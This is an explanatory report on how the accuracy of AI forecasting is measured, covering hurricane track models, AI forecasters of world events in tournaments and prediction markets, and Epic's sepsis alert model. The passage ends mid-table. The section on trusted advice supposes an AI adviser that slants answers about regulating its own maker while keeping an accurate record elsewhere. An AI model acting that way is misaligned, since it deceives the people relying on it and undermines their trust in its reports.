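The scorers aren't fully independent of the developer either. Cangialosi and Martinez co-wrote the *Nature* paper, as did James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief whose tallies journalists often quote. An outside check supports their findings about storm tracks. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau and Renard, who work at a French research institute and the insurer AXA, compared DeepMind's method with the leading European physics model. They used the European model's full set of scenarios, which is a fairer match for DeepMind's 50 than a single run. DeepMind's method forecast location better for 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated, but they found remaining weaknesses in intensity and in how widely its scenarios spread.

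The model's lead in track forecasting continued in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the meteorologist Michael Lowry, uses Franklin's data to compare the model with the official forecasts up to 6 September. The model's track errors were as much as 30% smaller at five days, and its intensity errors were about the same. These results combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. They include no Atlantic hurricanes, because the season's first, Isaias, formed only in October, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). They probably depend heavily on the Pacific, where the model's advantage at five days had also been larger in 2025. Isaias hit the Florida Panhandle. DeepMind's model had forecast a track towards the western Panhandle from the start, while conventional models at first forecast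 one towards Louisiana.

### A clean record of few storms

Few organisations can collect evidence this clean. A forecast that a hurricane will hit Louisiana is wrong if the storm hits Florida instead. Satellites follow the storm whatever the forecast said, so there are no selective labels, and anyone can see within days roughly where it went. The scores measure accuracy, though, not lives saved. People act on forecasts, and nobody can observe how many would have died in Jamaica if the warnings had been worse.

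The record is also smaller than it looks, because successive forecasts of one storm tend to share their errors. The Atlantic comparison covers at most 11 named storms, since it leaves out the first two of 2025, which came before DeepMind's model was available. The 59 five-day forecasts were issued six hours apart, so their starting times cover less than 15 days. At five days, the gap between DeepMind's model (173.1 nautical miles) and the official forecast (168.5) could easily be due to chance.

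Evidence is scarcest for rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The Atlantic had 23 such episodes in 2025, which made up about 10% of forecasts. The NHC scores forecasts of rapid intensification with the critical success index, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of times it was predicted, happened, or both. The index ignores the many easy cases in which it was neither predicted nor observed. Over 2023–2025, official forecasts scored higher than the models the NHC compared them with, but DeepMind's model was live for only the last of those seasons.

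Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, gives a reason to expect AI models to struggle with hurricane intensity. Storms often strengthen over open ocean, where direct measurements are sparse and satellites capture only part of the storm, so the models have little detailed data to learn from. Kieu cites Hurricane Polo, which grew from a tropical storm to Category 5 in 24 hours off Mexico in September 2026. DeepMind's model did well on Hurricane Melissa, but both the company and the NHC's science officer, Wallace Hogsett, warned against judging it by one storm.

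The model also keeps changing, which limits how far its 2025 record applies to later versions. Google DeepMind began running an updated version in October 2025, raised the number of scenarios from 50 to 1,000 for 2026, and by September was showing output from an experimental successor. Hogsett and Santos, in *NOAA Updates on Science and Technology*, note that the best model often differs from one season to the next, partly because of such changes. The company has released the version that ran in the 2025 season, so outsiders can now test it on old storms.

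### How a model reaches the forecasters

*User-Responsive Diagnostic Forecast Evaluation Approaches* (Brown, Nance and colleagues, 2023) describes the programme with the NHC's most detailed published rules for admitting experimental models, which ran from 2010 to 2014. Each developer ran one fixed version of its model on storms from the previous two or three seasons and delivered the results by mid-April. The National Center for Atmospheric Research, a separate institution, evaluated them by the end of May. The NHC then chose which models its forecasters would see live from August.

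The rules made it hard to choose flattering cases. Under the instructions in HFIP (2014), from the government's hurricane forecast improvement project, developers were to include every storm from August to October in the three preceding years. They could add storms from other months only if they included every storm from all three seasons. The NHC also expected a larger improvement from a model tested on a smaller sample.

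The main guideline for track forecasts was that a model's average error should be 3–4% below those of the previous year's three best models. The NHC's own errors were shrinking by about that much each year. A model could also qualify by reducing the error of a multi-model average by the same percentage, or by being consistent from run to run. In 2025, DeepMind's live track errors were at least 4% below the best physics model's in 15 of the 16 comparisons above.

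A good average error did not guarantee that the NHC would accept a model. Brown and colleagues describe one it rejected, which often gave the best intensity forecasts at middle lead times but was also often the worst, with some errors between 60 and 100 knots. The NHC accepted another that was clearly better than one of the three leading models, better than a second at some lead times, and about as good as the third. To compare two models, the evaluators subtracted one's error from the other's on each forecast, then averaged the differences. This removes much of the variation between easy and hard storms, which makes smaller improvements detectable.

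The NHC judged track and intensity separately, which is useful because a model can forecast one well and the other poorly. In 2025, Lowry writes, the European weather centre's AI model beat the conventional European model on track but had essentially no skill on intensity.

DeepMind's model came into use through a less formal process. Hogsett and Santos describe a research agreement under which the NHC and Google together checked the model and fitted it into the NHC's systems, before it was used live on an experimental basis in 2025. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett says that the NHC tested the AI tools thoroughly before using them for operational decisions, and that forecasters began to use them as they gained experience during the season. Neither account gives a numerical score that the model had to reach.

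After that season, the NHC added the model to its consensus aids, which average several models' forecasts. By June 2026 it was one of six equally weighted models in the main track average and one of eight in an intensity average. A better model doesn't always improve an average. When the NHC replaced two physics models in 2023, the track averages improved but the average for the size of Atlantic storms got worse, according to *Evaluating the Operational Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System Version 1 (HAFSv1) Models* (Martinez, Hogsett and colleagues, 2024).

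Specialists still decide the official forecast. They want it to be steady as well as accurate, because officials can't keep ordering and cancelling evacuations. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its predictions jumped around before settling on a shift to the east. The NHC moved its forecast east gradually, accepting a larger average error to make it easier to act on.

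## AI forecasters of world events: past questions, live tournaments and real money

Most forecasts of world events, such as whether a government will fall or a central bank will cut interest rates, are probabilities, so a single outcome can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right. Several companies now sell such forecasts from AI systems. They build these systems mainly by giving large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) search tools and a research procedure to follow. By the summer of 2026, the best of these systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. The evidence for this comes from live tournaments, because a system can do well on past questions without being good at forecasting.

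### Scoring a probability

The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is (p − y)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster answers three questions:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the government fall by June? | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
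| Will the central bank cut rates in May? | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Will the ceasefire collapse this month? | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.137 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes that a rate cut is 60% likely can expect a score of 0.24 by answering 60%, and a worse score of 0.40 by answering 100%.

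Calibration is the match between forecast probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Three questions are far too few to check this. A bank tests calibration at a single probability, 1%, when it counts the days on which losses exceed its value-at-risk. Scientists can test hurricane models the same way, because 15 out of 50 scenarios taking a storm over Louisiana amounts to a 30% forecast.

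A perfectly calibrated forecaster can be less useful than one who is worse calibrated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an imaginary conclave of 100 cardinals. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope, which is perfectly calibrated because one in a hundred succeeds. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, because 20% of the favourites win rather than the forecast 10%, but is much more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the second forecaster ahead only narrowly, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

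Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b will average b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin flips but 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. As with hurricane forecasts, a fair comparison therefore has to give everyone the same questions or adjust for difficulty.

### Why past questions mislead

A live test can't be scored until the outcomes are known, so developers often run backtests on past events instead, restricting the system to information from before a chosen date. This restriction is hard to enforce with language models.

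The model may have read the answer during training. Developers publish a cutoff date for their training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that the data may still include later information. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023 and normally answered that there was no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since in October newspapers were already discussing a November visit.

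Many forecasting systems also search the web, and developers set the search engine to return only pages from before the chosen date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested these filters on about 390 past questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. One question, which opened in 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2017 missile database that its owners had updated through 2023, and a 2016 article whose list of related stories included a report of a launch in December 2023. A language model graded the pages, and its grades matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

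El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model forecast 93 questions from 2025. With only clean pages it scored 0.242, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With only pages that gave strong hints or the answer itself, it scored 0.108. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of leakage on an ordinary backtest, because they chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, and a real system would see clean pages too. But it shows leakage can make a forecaster with almost no skill look very good.

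Hindsight can also affect which questions a tester chooses. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. A tester in 2025 might include the question because the answer is known. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knew the test took place in 2025 could rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way. Questions that testers write afterwards from news reports can be worse. Nobody would have asked in advance whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, so a forecaster could guess from the question that one did.

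Testers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so the models couldn't have seen the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older of these questions. A model has the most information about the period just before its cutoff, so its forecasts tend to get worse for events further past the cutoff, with or without leakage. Zhang and Stadie proved that scores alone aren't enough to separate this effect from leakage.

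To measure the effect of leakage, where a model's training data contains the answers, researchers trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents about 988 questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. One document containing the answer improved the Brier score, where lower is better, by about 0.01, 16 documents improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. These are large effects in this field. In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best language model at 0.101 and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, at 0.081.

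Even a vague memory of an event can greatly improve a model's forecast. If an honest forecast misses by d, and leaked information moves it a fraction w of the way to the truth, the Brier score falls from d² to (1 − w)²d². Moving halfway therefore gives 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer. The benefit grows with d, so leakage helps most on questions that the model would otherwise get badly wrong. In the experiment, the gain was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of questions than on the easiest fifth, although the formula overestimated the gain on the hardest.

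Zhang and Stadie found a clear sign of leakage in one of the commercial models they tested, GPT-5.5. Compared with archived live forecasts from related models, its scores were 0.078 better just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). They found nothing significant in the other models, but those tests could have missed effects of 0.05 or more.

### Live tournaments

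Live tournaments avoid these problems by asking about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs one called ForecastBench, which has 500 questions in each round. Half come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. The other half ask about data series, such as share prices or the number of violent incidents in a region.

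In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 41% of the time.

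But the superforecasters made their predictions only once, in July 2024, and the AI systems answered different, later questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty to compare them. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays the same. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

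Entrants can also see a recent market price for each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with that price and found that 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so, with average Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. On ForecastBench's 100-point scale, where always answering 50% scores 50, the organisers' baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. A buyer whose question has no market price should therefore be wary of a high score on these questions.

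A forecaster's ForecastBench score also depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, so it can change over time. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts.

Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters more directly. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots entered its AI tournament, which had 297 scored questions. Ten professionals answered 99 of these, which Metaculus had drawn at random within some scheduling limits, and their answers were hidden from the bots. Metaculus then picked the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, so that luck on the 99 couldn't affect which bots it picked. It combined those bots' forecasts into one team forecast and did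 the same with the professionals' forecasts.

If an event happens, the head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). Metaculus reports that the bot team averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −1.25 is like the bots giving the actual outcome 79% when the professionals gave it 80%. The bot team averaged −20.03 in the previous comparison, from the second quarter of 2025, which is like giving 65% instead of 80%.

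Nine of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. The professionals could read and discuss each other's forecasts, so their individual scores partly reflect teamwork.

The Metaculus Cup is a contest in which people and AI systems compete on about fifty questions a season. In the spring of 2026, humans took the first two places and an AI from the startup Preseen came third. That summer, forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the next cup, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems were first, second and fifth when that cup ended on 5 September. The winning developer had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on his system.

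| Comparison | Questions | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Humans: 57 market and 521 data questions resolved, from 2024; AI systems: later questions | Best AI about level with superforecasters | One-sided p = 0.41 |
| Metaculus AI tournament, spring 2026 | 99 shared questions | Ten professionals ahead of ten bots by 1.25 points | 95% interval: professionals ahead by 4.87 to bots ahead by 2.37 |
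| Metaculus Cup, spring 2026 | About 50 | Humans 1st and 2nd, AI 3rd | Ranking only |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | About 50 in a typical season | AI 1st, 2nd and 5th | Ranking only |

The cup results are the most striking but the hardest to interpret. Paleka and colleagues explain that a forecaster who mainly wants to come first should gamble. If an election will affect many of the questions, the forecaster can answer them all as if one side were certain to win. This fails badly if the other side wins, but it gives a better chance of first place than honest probabilities do. With hundreds of entrants, the winner has probably been lucky as well as skilled. Three AI systems in the top five are better evidence than one winner, although systems built on similar models may get lucky together. The human entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock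 Among the Machines* (2026), written during the summer cup, a forecaster who works with Preseen described recent tournament successes as "more like exhibition results" than rigorous head-to-head contests.

### Profits as a track record

A bot that makes money on a prediction market has done better than the market price, and its owner has put money at risk. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market.

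If a trader has no skill and prices are fair, the chance of multiplying the original stake by 55,000 is at most 1 in 55,000, however the trader bets. Otherwise the bets would make money on average. Such a gain would be overwhelming evidence of skill for a trader picked in advance. But millions of Americans use Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, and if a million people had gambled this way, about 18 could have succeeded by luck. The losers would have attracted no attention, a problem known as survivorship bias.

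Skill is still the more likely explanation, because very few people would stake everything on about sixteen doublings in a row. A full list of the trades would help to settle whether it was skill, since luck is a much weaker explanation for a gain from thousands of small bets. The developer told Alexander that he couldn't repeat his gains because his AI had already taken the easy money. His profit may therefore show that a fast, thorough bot can find mispriced bets in small markets, which is a different skill from answering a question that a government cares about.

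When the summer cup ended, FutureSearch, another forecasting startup, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. This is less likely to be a lucky result picked from a million others, but three months of returns from one portfolio are also weak evidence.

Profits in a backtest, a trial on past prices, are even weaker evidence. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 trading strategies that users had written and backtested on Quantopian, an online platform. Each strategy had at least six months of later results. A strategy's Sharpe ratio in the backtest, roughly its average return divided by how much its returns vary, explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Strategies that users had backtested more often also tended to fall further short of their backtests, as one would expect if users kept adjusting them until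 they fitted the past. The study predates today's language models, but developers of AI forecasters can also rerun old questions as often as they like.

### From accurate forecasts to trusted advice

The researcher Carl Shulman argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that trustworthy AI advisers could greatly improve government. His main example is COVID-19. Advisers could have forecast early how much damage the pandemic would do, identified what was delaying vaccines, and told politicians how each choice would affect their chances of re-election. He thought leaders would have listened because they wanted results, and could have cited the advice to deflect blame. A leader who ignored an adviser that everyone trusted would look worse to voters if things went wrong.

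Shulman bases part of his case on an observed record. He compares AI advisers to science, which won people over, including some who disliked its conclusions, by producing discoveries they could check. But when the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that people would trust a model because they could see its "amazing track record", Shulman put more weight on verification. He said rival parties must be able to confirm, themselves or through people they trust, that an AI is honest. If computer scientists on the left and the right each train a model to predict accurately, examine its internal workings, and get the same answer, a voter who understands none of the details has a reason to believe that answer.

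Shulman is right to want more than a track record. He gives the example of someone who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that made it. A system could forecast elections and oil prices very accurately for years and still slant that answer. If none of the earlier questions had affected its maker's interests, people couldn't predict the slant from its record.

Alexander asked FutureSearch's and Preseen's systems how likely it was that Americans would get half as many colds by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. This agreement is encouraging, but it also has limits as evidence, because AI forecasters often use the same few language models and could share a mistake. Forecasts of AI progress may contain such a mistake. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every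 year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one within that time.

### Long-run questions and "what if we do X?"

Most of this evidence covers only a few months. A 2015 study of human forecasters found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as well as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is encouraging for questions about the next year, but it is little evidence about the next twenty years. AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to have a record on such long-range questions, and a model that makes a ten-year forecast will be obsolete by the time anyone can score the forecast.

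Unusual questions raise a similar doubt, because a system's record on ordinary questions can't show whether it forecasts unusual ones well. Alexander asked the same two systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, which his movement is working towards. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He decided, perhaps rightly, that the question was too unlike those on which AI forecasters had done well, but admitted that he was rejecting their advice the first time it seriously conflicted with his views.

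The most useful advice is often conditional, and much of it is impossible to score. Suppose an adviser gives a 20% chance of recession if the government cuts a tariff and 35% if it doesn't. The government cuts the tariff and there is no recession. The first forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04, but nobody can score the second. An adviser who had answered 20% and 5% would get the same score after giving the opposite advice.

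Scoring many such forecasts wouldn't fully solve the problem, because governments don't choose policies at random. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of a weak economy that helps the Democrats win an election and then continues into the following year. A forecaster could correctly predict that a Democratic win would be followed by a weak economy, even though the win didn't cause it. An AI could make separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in who wins. At least one company does something like this, but no study has measured how well it works.

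Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. It is also testing them on Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened, which they can't do with real events. It is unclear how far success in the game would carry over to real policy.

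### Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that most of the remaining error comes from chance, so skilled people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

The results so far are barely consistent with the prediction. AI systems have beaten the human entrants in an open contest and roughly matched superforecasters from 2024. The best test is the team contest on Metaculus, where the professionals were slightly ahead. The bots' rapid improvement doesn't settle the matter, because they would have had to catch up whether or not humans are near the limit of forecasting accuracy.

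In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* weighed the case that forecasting accuracy has a limit. A 2010 study had found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues, which suggests there may be little left to predict. Scott Alexander replied that sports leagues deliberately keep their contests close, and put the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. Kapoor and Narayanan will have been wrong if bot teams repeatedly beat professionals by a wide margin on political questions.

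### How forecasters qualify

Nobody licenses AI forecasters the way supervisors approve bank models, but tournament organisers have their own rules. ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new system on its main leaderboard. Metaculus picks its bot team by results on separate questions. It found that teams of the best two to ten bots did about equally well, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading on prediction markets as a final check on any forecasting system, with detailed results by topic and by how far ahead the forecasts were made.

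One of Preseen's founders says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts. Funds can judge the forecasts by whether they make money. Governments seldom get such a clear result, though the British government has used the forecasting company Mantic. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, treats its AI like another professional forecaster and uses its predictions to improve his own.

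## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals: the vendor's figure and the hospitals' records

Hospitals that use AI to warn of sepsis can't choose questions whose answers will be clear by a set date, as forecasting tournaments can. Doctors disagree about who has sepsis and when it began, and they often start treating it before the patient meets any formal definition.

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. A doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* says it can be hard to know which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

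The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of about half of American patients. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, the model sends doctors or nurses an alert to check the patient for sepsis. The alert doesn't include treatment advice, which is harder to evaluate.

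### AUROC and positive predictive value

Developers usually report a model's AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the alert threshold or on how common sepsis is, which makes it convenient for comparing models, but a nurse can't tell from it how likely an alert is to be right.

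That probability is the positive predictive value, and it can be low even when the AUROC is high. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 of Epic's model at three hospitals around Boston, where 3.3% of hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model flagged 62% of the patients who developed sepsis (its sensitivity) and raised no alert for 87.6% of the others (its specificity). In 10,000 hospitalisations, those rates give:

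| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 205 | 125 | 330 |
| No sepsis | 1,199 | 8,471 | 9,670 |
| Total | 1,404 | 8,596 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 205 / 1,404, or 14.6% (14.5% before rounding the inputs), which means about six false alerts for every true one. The alert is still informative, because it is five times as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without (62% against 12.4%). But few of the patients have sepsis, so most alerts are false. If 10% of patients had sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 36%.

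### Version 1 and the doctors' own suspicions

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018 and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan.

The abstract reports that the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The 63% figure is therefore not the share of cases it caught. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Alerts were most likely to help patients with sepsis whom doctors had been slow to give antibiotics, and the model flagged just 183 of these, or one in 38 of all the patients with alerts.

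In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Malcom reports two reasons why Epic's figure was so much higher, both from Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh didn't accuse Epic of miscalculating, but the Michigan researchers had used different criteria for sepsis and when it began, and he thought Epic's were of little use to a hospital.

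Epic replied, in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher alert threshold would suit attending doctors and nurses because it would produce fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also have missed more than 67% of sepsis cases, and it can't change the AUROC.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the timing more closely in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They scored version 1 three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at the same medical centre, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

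| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes predictions made after the patient had developed sepsis, so it doesn't measure early warning. The last row covers the period when a warning would have been most useful, and the model did slightly worse than guessing in that period.

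Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. Version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so the patient's score rises at 10:20. At 10:55 the patient meets the formal criteria. This counts as 35 minutes' warning from the model, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis at Michigan, doctors ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, and the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before that point.

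This is a form of leakage. An ordinary check for information from the future would miss it, because the antibiotic order came before the outcome. But the order came after the doctor's decision, which was when the advice could have helped.

Leakage probably explains only part of the fall in the AUROC of Epic's model from 0.62 to 0.47. Early predictions are also harder because the record contains less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, which suggests that more than half of the fall for Epic's model came from the difficulty of predicting earlier.

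Version 1 gave little useful warning in Houston either. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments. The alerts' positive predictive value was 7.6% when they counted only sepsis that followed within six hours, and 31.4% when they counted sepsis at any time in the visit. The higher figure includes alerts that came after the sepsis, as happened in half of the patients who had both.

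### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. The company trained it to predict sepsis under a published clinical definition, Sepsis-3, and built it so that each hospital could retrain it on its own patients' data. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and independent results have been broadly similar.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test. It covered 227,091 patient visits at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had retrained version 2 on local data. Staff saw its alerts, while version 1 ran silently on the same patients.

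For each health system, the researchers set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. They then checked, for each patient, whether version 2 gave any alert before sepsis and, for every prediction, whether sepsis followed within a given time. The ranges below run from the worst to the best of the four health systems.

| What they scored | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Evaluations per true case |
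|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient visit | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% | About 4–8 |
| Each prediction, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 | 2–4% | 24–69 |
| Each prediction, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 3–5% | 21–35 |
| Each prediction, sepsis later in the stay | 0.72–0.83 | 13–26% | 4–8 |

The last column is roughly 1 divided by the positive predictive value. A longer window makes more alerts count as correct, so the positive predictive value rises. But the AUROC tends to fall, because sepsis several days away is harder to predict. A team that wants a watchlist of patients for the rest of their stay might accept four to eight evaluations per case. A nurse who responds immediately to every alert would have to respond to between 24 and 69 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within four hours.

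Version 2 beat version 1 on every measure at all four health systems. Scored by patient visit, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a positive predictive value of 7–14%. At its best site, version 1 matched the figure Epic had originally published, which suggests that the disappointing result at Michigan in 2021 was partly due to conditions at that hospital. Michigan's patients are sicker than most. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine other hospitals in which version 1 also did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses.

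Version 2 also appears to depend less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, got a more mixed result from a silent trial of 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The AUROC of 0.89 changed little when they removed predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75, still far above version 1's 0.47, when they removed those made after a lactate test, which doctors often order when they first suspect sepsis.

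The 60% sensitivity in the four-system study somewhat overstates the model's performance. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. The model therefore caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases.

Doctors' decisions also affect the ground truth. Under Sepsis-3 as the researchers applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis doctors missed completely is therefore counted as not having it, which is a form of selective labels. And if an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient with failing organs, it can help to create the label by which it is counted as correct. This could favour version 2 over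 version 1, since staff saw only version 2's alerts. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch, so they think the effect was limited.

A model's measured performance varies even among accepted definitions of sepsis. Mass General Brigham had 5,832 cases of sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition, 3,881 by the one used for national surveillance, and 2,366 by the one used for hospital quality reports. The same predictions had AUROCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively.

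### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

Tuttle and colleagues found that how results are counted can matter even more than the definition. Their hospitals ran version 2 silently, and they scored the same 31,951 hospitalisations in three ways. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. It fell to 0.53, close to chance, when they assumed that each alert would mute further alerts for eight hours, as many hospitals do to spare their staff.

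An invented example with three patients shows how this happens. The model scores them every three hours, and a score of 25 or more raises an alert.

| Patient | Hour 3 | Hour 6 | Hour 9 | Hour 12 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 30 | 10 | 40 | Sepsis at hour 15 |
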